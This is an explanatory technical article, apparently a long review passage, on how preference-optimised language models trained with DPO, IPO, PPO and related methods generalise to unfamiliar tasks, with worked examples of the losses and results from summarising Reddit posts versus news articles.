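# How preference-optimised language models perform on unfamiliar tasks, and whether self-generated preference data can help

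## What are preference optimisation and out-of-distribution tasks?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same request, and training shifts the model towards answers like the marked ones. Developers use it late in building a chat assistant to make its answers more helpful or safer. An out-of-distribution task differs from the tasks in the training data, for example by having a different subject, a different format or harder problems. Comparisons are scarce and expensive, so any collection of them covers a small part of what users will ask, and a model trained on that part may do worse on other requests.

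### From a pretrained model to preferences

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The resulting model gives a probability distribution over continuations of a text, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but it goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of 2009, because pretraining did not teach it to stop after the answer.

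Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses, and they write π(y|x) for the probability of response y given prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, to make those responses more probable. This teaches the format of an answer but does not penalise bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the better answers from a dialogue dataset. The probability of the worse answers, which they had left out of training, rose too, and sometimes ended above that of the better ones.

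A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response apologises and offers a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

To turn such marks into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a hidden score r(x, y), called its reward, and makes the chance that people prefer one response depend only on the difference in scores:

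P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The assumption can fail even when each rater is consistent. Zeng and colleagues describe three such raters, of whom two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, so a reward fitted to pooled labels is a compromise that depends on who did the labelling.

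Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley–Terry model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an added output layer that returns a single number, to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They then train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over training prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself writes. The reference policy π_ref is usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The constant β sets the price of moving away. At β = 0.1, a response that has become twenty times as likely as it was under π_ref costs 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 units of reward.

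*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. However, the penalty is averaged only over training prompts, so it does not directly limit how the policy responds to other kinds of prompts.

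### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. Their starting point is that, for any reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But if one solves the equation for r and takes the difference between two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and only log-probabilities remain, which a language model provides anyway. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

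L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to π_ref, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. The quantity β log[π/π_ref] scores each response, so the trained policy also serves as an implicit reward model, whereas RLHF uses a separate, explicit one.

For example, a Reddit post might describe a flatmate who owes rent. The chosen summary states the debt and the writer's question, while the rejected one reads "flatmate trouble, advice please". β is 0.1, and π_ref gives the two summaries log-probabilities of −30 and −24, so the shorter, rejected summary is more likely. At the start, the policy equals π_ref, so both log-ratio terms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later, the policy gives −28 and −26. The chosen summary has gained 2 and the rejected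 one has lost 2, so the margin inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.4. σ(0.4) is about 0.60, and the loss is down to 0.51. The loss has fallen even though the rejected summary is still about seven times as likely as the chosen one, because the loss measures movement relative to π_ref, not which summary the policy is more likely to write.

Suppose training had instead left the log-probabilities at −31 for the chosen summary and −29 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (−1) − 0.1 × (−5), again 0.4, and the loss is again 0.51, but the chosen summary is now less likely than it was before training. Both summaries have lost probability to other texts, and the pair contains no information about whether those texts are any good.

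The size of each update also depends on the margin. DPO gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the implicit reward ranks it. Leaving β aside, the weight is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.40 once the margin reaches 0.4, and would be 0.60 for a pair ranked in the wrong order by the same amount.

### Online and offline methods

DPO is an offline method because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and never samples from the model during training. Online methods train on new responses sampled from the current version of the model.

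PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the usual optimiser for the RLHF objective. It samples responses, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy in clipped steps, using a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so a response becomes more likely when its reward is above that average.

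Among the offline alternatives, IPO (identity preference optimisation) addresses a weakness that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified in DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every label favours one response, the optimal policy under DPO gives the other zero probability, however strong the penalty. IPO's objective instead sets a finite target for the margin between the two, and it explicitly includes μ, the behaviour policy that wrote the responses in the data. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *KTO*, needs only single responses marked desirable or undesirable, not pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), from Hong and colleagues, trains in one stage by adding to the SFT loss a term that favours the odds of the chosen response over those of the rejected one, and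 it uses no reference policy.

Preference training is now used alongside SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the answer is right. Lambert says the preference stage mainly teaches style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If that is right, there is reason to expect problems on tasks unlike the training data, because the style that suits a forum doesn't suit a newspaper.

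### What can change between training and use

A preference example comes about in steps. A prompt arrives, some source writes two responses, and somebody labels one of them better. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the probability of an example as the corresponding product:

P(prompt) × P(pair of responses | prompt) × P(label | responses, prompt)

Each factor can differ between training and use.

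Prompt shift is a change in the prompts, whether in topic, task or difficulty. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) includes a test in which models trained on human preferences over summaries of informal Reddit posts have to summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Reddit is the source domain, because it supplied the training preferences, and news is the target domain.

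Response shift is a change in the responses. Suppose the labelled pairs hold one-sentence summaries from an older model, and the policy in training drifts towards five-sentence summaries. The posts are the same, but none of the labels cover summaries of that length. Zeng and colleagues warn that this mismatch can hurt DPO significantly, since DPO never samples from the policy it is training. When the SFT model that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues partially remedy the mismatch by first fitting the reference policy to the chosen responses, so that it at least resembles the source of the data. Jian and Yang keep this factor fixed in their scheme, reasoning that an offline dataset fixes the response pairs. That is true during training, but in use the policy writes its own responses, which may not resemble those in the dataset.

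Preference shift is a change in what counts as better. Reddit readers may like a casual one-line summary that takes a side, while a news editor wants a neutral one with names and dates. Given the same two summaries of an article, they would label different ones as better. Jian and Yang also consider a change in the mix of user groups, which can change the prompts, the preferences, or both.

In practice, a change of domain usually involves several factors at once. Moving from Reddit to news alters the texts, the kind of summary a model tends to write and the standard a reader applies, so a drop in quality alone is not enough to identify the cause.

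Prompt shift also includes harder problems of a familiar kind. If a model is trained on preference pairs from school arithmetic and then tested on competition mathematics, the test prompts are of a kind that was rare or absent in training. This is simpler than a change of domain in one respect, because the standard for judging responses stays the same and a correct solution is still preferred to an incorrect one. But harder problems usually need longer solutions, so some response shift tends to occur as well.

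### How researchers measure the difference

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can report accuracy. For open-ended writing, they usually report the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison response. A win rate means little unless readers know what the model was compared with. Hong and colleagues tested one of their models on two versions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of single instructions. The model won 91% of the time against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and 12% against GPT-4.

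The judge is usually another language model, because human judges are slow and expensive. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-5-nano choose between each model's output and a human-written reference, shown in random order so that position would not affect the result. They checked the judge on a question-answering task against three human annotators per domain, with 60 items in each domain. The judge agreed with the annotators 62–80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 69–77% of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another annotator on those questions, but they did not check it on summaries.

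The generalisation gap is the source-domain score minus the target-domain score. It is easy to misread, as some summarisation results from Karouzos and colleagues show. The three rows below show versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and both win rates are against human-written references.

| Training | Win rate on Reddit (source) | Win rate on news (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
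| SFT on Reddit | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |

The DPO model has the largest gap but also writes the best news summaries. Selecting the model with the smallest gap would favour the SFT model, which scores 22 points lower on news. The pretrained model has a gap of 29 points before any fine-tuning, so part of every gap reflects the difficulty of the two domains and the quality of their references rather than the effect of preference training. A gap can be negative when the target domain is easier.

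"Loss on unfamiliar tasks" can therefore mean at least two things. A model may gain less on the target than on the source, as the DPO model does here, gaining 30 points over SFT on Reddit and 22 on news. Or it may do worse on the target than it did before preference training. Only the second kind of loss would give someone with the target task a reason to skip preference training altogether, and detecting it requires the starting model's score on the same target.

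Neither measure shows whether a model's responses are all alike, so a model could win most comparisons by using one serviceable template for every article. Researchers therefore also measure output diversity by sampling many responses to one prompt and comparing them. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. They counted distinct word sequences, measured how much the summaries differed in meaning (one minus the average similarity of their numerical representations), and used another model to estimate how often sentences contradicted or implied one another. High diversity is not always good, because summaries of one article can differ in wording but should not disagree about what happened.

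### What a model can supply for itself

If labelled comparisons for a new task are scarce, the model might produce its own. "Self-generated preference data" covers several methods, which differ in how much they still rely on sources outside the model.

A model supplies the responses whenever developers sample from it, so ordinary RLHF data is already partly self-generated. In the standard recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes both responses and people only choose between them. A model supplies the labels when it judges its own outputs. Constitutional AI moves in this direction. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes it as having models critique and revise their own outputs according to predefined principles, which people still have to provide. A model can also supply the prompts,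 for instance by inventing new mathematics problems to practise on.

Many methods mix these sources. SPIN, which Zeng and colleagues cover, pairs a human demonstration with the model's own response to the same prompt and always marks the demonstration as preferred. The model supplies one response in each pair but no preference judgements. In the pseudo-labelling that Karouzos and colleagues test, a larger teacher model writes the chosen response and the rejected one comes from the original dataset, so the data is synthetic but none of it comes from the model being trained. In mathematics, an answer key can determine which of two sampled solutions is marked as chosen. Any improvement from these oracle labels is partly due to the key as well as the model.

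The distinction matters because data from outside the model can carry information about the new task that the model lacks. For example, news articles show what news looks like, and human labels show what news readers want. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left its behaviour out of distribution as an open question. That question has two parts, which are how much performance a preference-optimised model loses on unfamiliar tasks and whether data it generates itself can recover the loss. Such data might not help, because a model that writes poor answers to a new kind of prompt may be just as poor at judging them.

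## Why would a preference-optimised model depend on its training data?

In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) argue that preference-optimised models struggle with new tasks because the optimal policy under DPO and IPO depends on μ, the behaviour policy that generated the responses in the preference data. If so, two teams could ask the same people about the same prompts, collect unlimited labels, and still end up with different models because they showed people different responses. The argument holds only under certain conditions, and it applies more directly to changes in the responses than to changes in the prompts.

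### The optimal policy

The formula behind the argument comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who looked for the policy that maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′|x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here the policy π writes y, the behaviour policy μ writes y′, and p(y ≻ y′|x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Ψ can be any function that never decreases, so a response that more people prefer never counts for less. The solution is

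π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( E_{y′~μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′|x))] / β )

This has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy, but with an average over comparisons in place of the reward. To compute the average for a response y, we take the probability that y is preferred to each response μ could generate, apply Ψ to it, and weight the result by how likely μ is to generate that response. As before, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref, and ∝ omits the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

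IPO uses the identity, Ψ(q) = q, so the average is the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call this the expected preference for y. DPO uses the logit, Ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 for a 50% preference and 4.6 for a 99% preference, and grows without limit as the preference approaches 100%. However, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the logit version as DPO's solution only when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

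### An example with three responses

Choi and colleagues illustrate the dependence on μ with one prompt and three possible responses. Each entry below is the probability that people prefer the response in the row to the one in the column.

| | against y0 | against y1 | against y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| y1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Summaries of a Reddit post could produce numbers like these. Suppose y1 is a copy of y0 with the last sentence cut off halfway, so almost everyone prefers y0. Suppose y2 is a different kind of summary, which 70% of people prefer to y0 and 75% prefer to y1. The other 25% dislike y2 enough to choose even the truncated summary over it. Most people prefer y2 to each of the others, so it is the natural choice.

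If μ produces the three responses equally often, the expected preference for y0 is (0.5 + 0.99 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.60. It is about 0.25 for y1 and 0.65 for y2, so y2 leads. If μ instead produces y1 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, the expected preference for y0 becomes 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.81. It is about 0.39 for y1 and 0.71 for y2, so y0 leads. The underlying preferences are the same in both cases, but y0 is almost always preferred to y1, and most comparisons are now against y1. If y0 and y2 make up equal shares of the remaining data, y0 leads once y1 makes up more than about 45% of the total.

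Choi and colleagues also trained policies on this example. They drew 10,000 pairs under each version of μ, sampled the labels using the probabilities in the table, and used a uniform reference policy with β = 1. DPO and IPO favoured y2 on the uniform data but y0 on the skewed data, while their method, SRPO, favoured y2 on both.

The DPO result doesn't follow from the formula, although Choi and colleagues present the formula as covering both methods. With the logit, y0 scores 1.25 and y2 scores 0.65 even when μ is uniform, because the logit gives so much weight to the 99% preference for y0 over y1. The formula would therefore put y0 first on both datasets. What DPO actually does here follows from a condition in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which holds for any preferences. Writing θ(y) for the implicit reward β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the DPO optimum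 satisfies, for every response y,

E_{y′~μ}[p(y ≻ y′|x)] = E_{y′~μ}[σ(θ(y) − θ(y′))]

In other words, DPO chooses implicit rewards so that the predicted chance of y beating a response from μ equals the actual chance. The right-hand side rises with θ(y), so the response with the highest expected preference also gets the highest implicit reward. DPO and IPO therefore rank responses in the same order relative to the reference policy, but differ in how far apart they place them. Solving the two conditions for Choi and colleagues' settings gives these policies:

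| Data and method | y0 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform μ, IPO | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Uniform μ, DPO | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Skewed μ, IPO | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Skewed μ, DPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The IPO policies barely differ because β = 1 is a heavy penalty on a quantity that can only range from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, the change in μ would cut the probability of y2 under IPO from 62% to 25%.

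The Borda count, an old voting method, also ranks options by how well they do on average against the others. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) makes this connection, describing DPO as a Bradley–Terry voting rule tilted towards the reference policy. A known weakness of the Borda count is that adding near-copies of a losing candidate can change the winner, and the skewed data do much the same by adding copies of y1.

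Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed μ, there are preferences for which IPO fails to rank the head-to-head winner first. They also prove that for any preferences with such a winner, some μ makes IPO rank it first. Their proof uses data that contain more of the responses people prefer. In the example, data consisting mostly of y2 would work. This is a reason to collect comparisons among good responses, although one has to know roughly which responses are good in advance.

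### When μ cancels out

Suppose that preferences do follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) for some reward r. The logit is the inverse of σ, so the average in the formula becomes

E_{y′~μ}[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] = r(x, y) − E_{y′~μ}[r(x, y′)]

The last term is the same for every y, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. That leaves π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the ordinary RLHF optimum and does not contain μ. Conversely, if the same implicit rewards satisfied the DPO condition for every μ, they would have to predict every comparison correctly, which is what it means for preferences to be Bradley–Terry.

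The preferences in the example are far from fitting a Bradley–Terry reward. If y0 beats y1 99% of the time, the reward of y0 must be 4.6 higher. If y1 beats y2 25% of the time, the reward of y1 must be 1.1 lower than that of y2. So the reward of y0 should be 3.5 higher than that of y2, and y0 should beat y2 97% of the time, but in the table it does so only 30% of the time. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this check into a general measure by adding up the log-odds of the preferences around a triangle of responses (y0 over y1, y1 over y2, y2 over y0). The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when a Bradley–Terry reward exists. Here it is 4.6 − 1.1 + 0.8 = 4.3. A larger model can't remove this kind of error, because it comes from assuming that each response has a single score. The error can occur even without a cycle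 in the preferences, since the example has a consistent order of y2, then y0, then y1.

It's less clear how often real preferences depart from Bradley–Terry by enough to matter. Chen and colleagues built preference tables for 7,497 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on five qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. About 66% of the tables were "strongly transitive", meaning that preferences grow stronger the further apart two responses are in the ranking. They prove that μ cannot reverse IPO's ranking in these cases. Under 2% of the tables contained cycles, and the remaining third fit neither description. But the researchers created much of the inconsistency by picking one of the five qualities at random for each pair of responses. This simulates people judging different pairs by different standards, but doesn't measure how often they do so.

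For IPO, μ does not cancel even when preferences are perfectly Bradley–Terry. Suppose two responses have rewards 2 and 1. Against opponents with reward −4, they win 99.75% and 99.33% of the time, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Against opponents with reward 2, they win 50% and 27% of the time, a difference of 23 points. At β = 0.1, IPO makes the better response 1.04 times as likely as the other (relative to π_ref) when the opponents have reward −4, and 10 times as likely when they have reward 2. The order is the same in both cases because Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive, but the policy from the second dataset is much more concentrated.

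The cancellation for DPO also assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the right reward. Wills and colleagues distinguish this from the Bradley–Terry assumption and cite work by Gopalan and others on what happens when the policy class is too restricted. A model from a class that is too restricted has to make errors somewhere, and because the loss averages over the data, its errors are smallest on the comparisons that μ produces most often.

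Limited data have a similar effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair in which people prefer y to y′ 80% of the time. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour y, in which case DPO's optimum rules out y′. μ determines which pairs get so few labels. In the skewed data from the example, only 4.5% of pairs compare y0 with y2, against 22% in the uniform data, while 49% compare y1 with itself and contain no information. With 10,000 pairs for one prompt, there would still be about 450 comparisons of y0 with y2. A dataset with one pair per prompt leaves most comparisons unlabelled whatever μ is.

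### Dependence on the reference policy and on Ψ

Li, Lan and Qi (2025) argue more broadly in *InSPO* that the optimal policy also changes with the reference policy and with Ψ, neither of which has anything to do with what people want. In their example, the policy must choose between two candidates. The first beats response a 90% of the time and response b 20% of the time, while the second beats each of them 56% of the time. If a and b are equally common among the comparison responses, the second candidate wins by 0.56 to 0.55 when Ψ is the identity, but the first wins by 0.41 to 0.24 when Ψ is the logit. If a makes up 90% of the comparison responses, the first also wins under the identity, by 0.83 to 0.56.

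Li and colleagues assume that the reference policy writes the comparison responses, and they leave out the KL penalty. Their π_ref is therefore μ, and the second half of the example shows the dependence on μ again. In ordinary DPO and IPO, the reference policy also multiplies the whole formula, but that is the purpose of the KL penalty. The result for Ψ is a fair criticism of the general objective, but it applies less directly to DPO as people train it. The preferences in the example do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and by Chen and colleagues' condition DPO would rank by expected preference and put the second candidate higher, as IPO does.

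*InSPO* proposes giving the policy the alternative response, y′, as well as the prompt. The best reply is then the response most likely to beat y′, whichever increasing Ψ is used and however often y′ occurs. Li and colleagues prove that this policy scores at least as well on the general objective as one given only the prompt, and that the advantage disappears when preferences are separable into one score per response, as they are under Bradley–Terry. However, they supply y′ only during training, so that the deployed model doesn't need an alternative to be generated first. The proof of invariance covers the policy that takes y′ as input, so it doesn't establish that the deployed model is invariant too.

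### Responses missing from the data

So far, μ has given every response some probability. Real datasets contain only a few of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt, and the DPO loss depends only on those few. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which *a* beats *b*. DPO's loss is lowest when *b* has zero probability, however the rest is divided between *a* and *c*. A policy that gives *a* and *c* a probability of 0.5 each therefore minimises the loss, even though *c* is the worst response. The loss also failed to control where the probability went when both summaries in a pair lost probability to other texts. Liu and colleagues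 fix this in their example by adding an SFT term that raises the probability of *a*.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version, that a policy can minimise the DPO loss however it divides probability among uncovered responses. This holds even if preferences are Bradley–Terry, so μ cancels only if there is also full coverage. IPO has the same requirement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its loss has a single optimum when μ and π_ref can produce the same set of responses.

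The minimisers of a loss don't fully determine what training will do, because training starts from π_ref and moves in small steps. Kim and colleagues show that in an idealised model where each response has its own adjustable score, a gradient step doesn't change the score of a response that is not in the data, so a bad response that is missing from the data stays about as likely as before. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so training on some responses can also change the probabilities of others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response that resembled the chosen one became noticeably more likely. When they trained on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities between responses. Preference data therefore affect responses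 outside the dataset through similarities that the loss doesn't control.

### New prompts

The closed-form optimum is defined separately for each prompt x, and the behaviour policy μ is a distribution over responses to that prompt. Doubling the share of Reddit posts in the training data therefore leaves the optimal policy for every prompt unchanged. The loss contains no term for a prompt that never occurs in training. Choi and colleagues infer poor performance on new tasks from dependence on μ, but this skips a step, because a model could do well or badly on news articles whether it depends on μ heavily or not at all.

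Some results do cover a change of prompts. Let d₀ be the distribution of training prompts and d₁ that of the new ones, and let gap(x) be the reward that the trained policy loses on prompt x compared with the best possible policy. Liu and colleagues assume that no prompt is more than C times as common under d₁ as under d₀. Since gap(x) is never negative,

E_{x~d₁}[gap(x)] = E_{x~d₀}[(d₁(x)/d₀(x)) · gap(x)] ≤ C · E_{x~d₀}[gap(x)]

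For example, suppose 10% of the training prompts are news articles and the rest are Reddit posts, and people then use the model only on similar news articles. C is 10, so the average loss on news is at most ten times the average training loss. In the worst case, all of the model's errors are on news.

This step works for any policy, including one trained with DPO. Liu and colleagues add a bound on the loss in training, which they prove for a regularised method and not for plain DPO. The method optimises the policy against an unfavourable choice of reward model, with a penalty on reward models that fit the data badly. In practice, this means adding an SFT loss to DPO. With N preference pairs, the resulting bound on the loss on new prompts is proportional to C/√N, so if C is ten times larger, keeping the same bound takes a hundred times as many pairs. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences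 and data that cover the best policy's responses, but the data don't have to cover bad responses. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound is more useful for seeing how the loss scales than for predicting its size.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on two chat benchmarks whose prompts differ from the training prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for response length, one model trained with their method won 23.3% of comparisons against GPT-4, while the version trained with DPO won 21.2%. For a second model the difference was only 0.15 points. To check that the training prompts covered the benchmarks, they turned each prompt into a vector of 1,536 numbers and plotted the prompts along the two directions in which the training prompts varied most. The benchmark prompts fell in the same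 region as the training prompts. But prompts that overlap in two directions can be far apart in the others, so the plot is weak evidence that C is small.

The training prompts may contain no examples from a new domain or of a harder kind of problem. C is then infinite, and the bound places no limit on the loss. The model's behaviour on such prompts depends on how its network generalises from the training prompts, which neither the bound nor the closed-form optimum describes.

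## How well do preference-optimised models do on unfamiliar tasks?

There is no theoretical limit on how badly a preference-optimised model may do on prompts missing from its training data, so researchers have had to measure its performance. They have most closely studied models trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested on news articles. In most of these tests, preference training produced better news summaries than SFT alone. But the size of the benefit varies a lot between methods and models, and on one question-answering test every preference method made a model worse.

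### Early results with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of adapting LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight model from Meta. The first used only SFT, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with their summaries. The second added RLHF with PPO, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. The third, best-of-16, sampled sixteen summaries from the SFT model and returned the one that the same reward model scored highest. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones for Reddit posts and news articles.

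RLHF beat SFT on both Reddit and news, and best-of-16 beat RLHF. All three did worse on news than on Reddit by similar amounts, so RLHF kept its lead over SFT on news but was no more robust to the change of domain.

The results were different for general instructions, which Kirk and colleagues tested using models released by another group. One unfamiliar test was AlpacaEval, and the other contained instructions with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. RLHF again beat SFT on every test. On AlpacaEval, the generalisation gaps were about equal, although RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher than on familiar instructions. On the multi-step instructions, RLHF lost much less of its performance than SFT. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the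 shift, but they call the evidence mixed, and only one of their tests clearly supports the idea.

The study's check of GPT-4 against human raters is a reason for caution about the news result. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time, and the SFT summary to the reference 8% of the time. The human raters preferred each to the reference 30% of the time, showing no advantage for RLHF. The sample is tiny (GPT-4's two figures differ by four articles), but it is the study's only human evidence comparing RLHF with SFT on news.

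Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They created milder shifts within Reddit, for example by training on posts from a relationship-advice forum and testing on posts from other forums. A separately trained reward model scored the summaries. On the unfamiliar posts, best-of-N sampling scored highest at the largest model size, followed by RLHF and then SFT. RLHF's generalisation gap shrank as the models grew.

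RLHF made outputs less diverse. When the largest OPT model wrote sixteen summaries of one post, its score for distinct word sequences was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF, and its score for differences in meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Summaries of different posts remained about as varied as before, so the loss of variety was mostly among summaries of the same post. In the LLaMA experiments, raising the KL penalty reduced diversity further, even though the penalty keeps the policy close to the more varied SFT model. Raising it also generally lowered win rates.

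### From Reddit posts to news articles

That study used only PPO for preference training. Karouzos and colleagues tested the same shift from Reddit to news with five methods and two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They trained each model with SFT on Reddit summaries, then with preference training on about 92,000 human comparisons, also from Reddit. The table shows percentage win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

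| Training on Reddit | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | Llama: gap | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news | OLMo: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 | 2.64 |
| SFT only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 | 4.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 | −0.96 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 40.88 | 39.64 | 1.24 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 67.27 | 54.00 | 13.27 |
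| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 | 6.51 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 | 8.30 |

On news, the Llama models trained with DPO, GRPO and PPO score within two points of one another, and all three are more than 20 points ahead of SFT. On Reddit, their scores range from 44% to 90%. The gaps of DPO and PPO differ by 47 points, of which 46 come from the Reddit scores and fewer than 2 from the news scores. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Llama results that offline methods such as DPO transfer poorly, because DPO's gap is more than eight times that of GRPO. But someone who wanted news summaries from one of these models would have little reason to prefer any of the three methods over the others, at least on win rate.

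In percentage points, DPO's improvement over SFT on news was 73% of its improvement on Reddit. Win rates near 100% are hard to raise, so log-odds, the scale used for rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, is also useful for comparing the gains. In log-odds, DPO gained 1.8 over SFT on Reddit and 0.9 on news, so about half of the improvement carried over to news.

Oddly, after PPO training on Reddit posts with a reward model fitted to Reddit preferences, Llama wrote worse Reddit summaries than the SFT model but much better news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as a shift towards the target domain, but that doesn't explain it. It could be a real effect of PPO, or the judge may reward something, such as length, in one domain and not in the other. The negative gap doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since a model can get one by failing at the task it was trained on.

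ORPO did worst on Llama, at 35.30% on news, slightly below SFT alone. This isn't quite a fair test of ORPO, because Hong and colleagues designed it to replace the separate SFT stage, not to follow it. When Karouzos and colleagues applied ORPO directly to the pretrained Llama, it reached 47.60% on news. DPO did need the SFT stage. Without it, DPO still won 85.17% of comparisons on Reddit but only 38.29% on news. SFT on Reddit summaries added 5 points to DPO's score in the familiar domain and 20 in the unfamiliar one.

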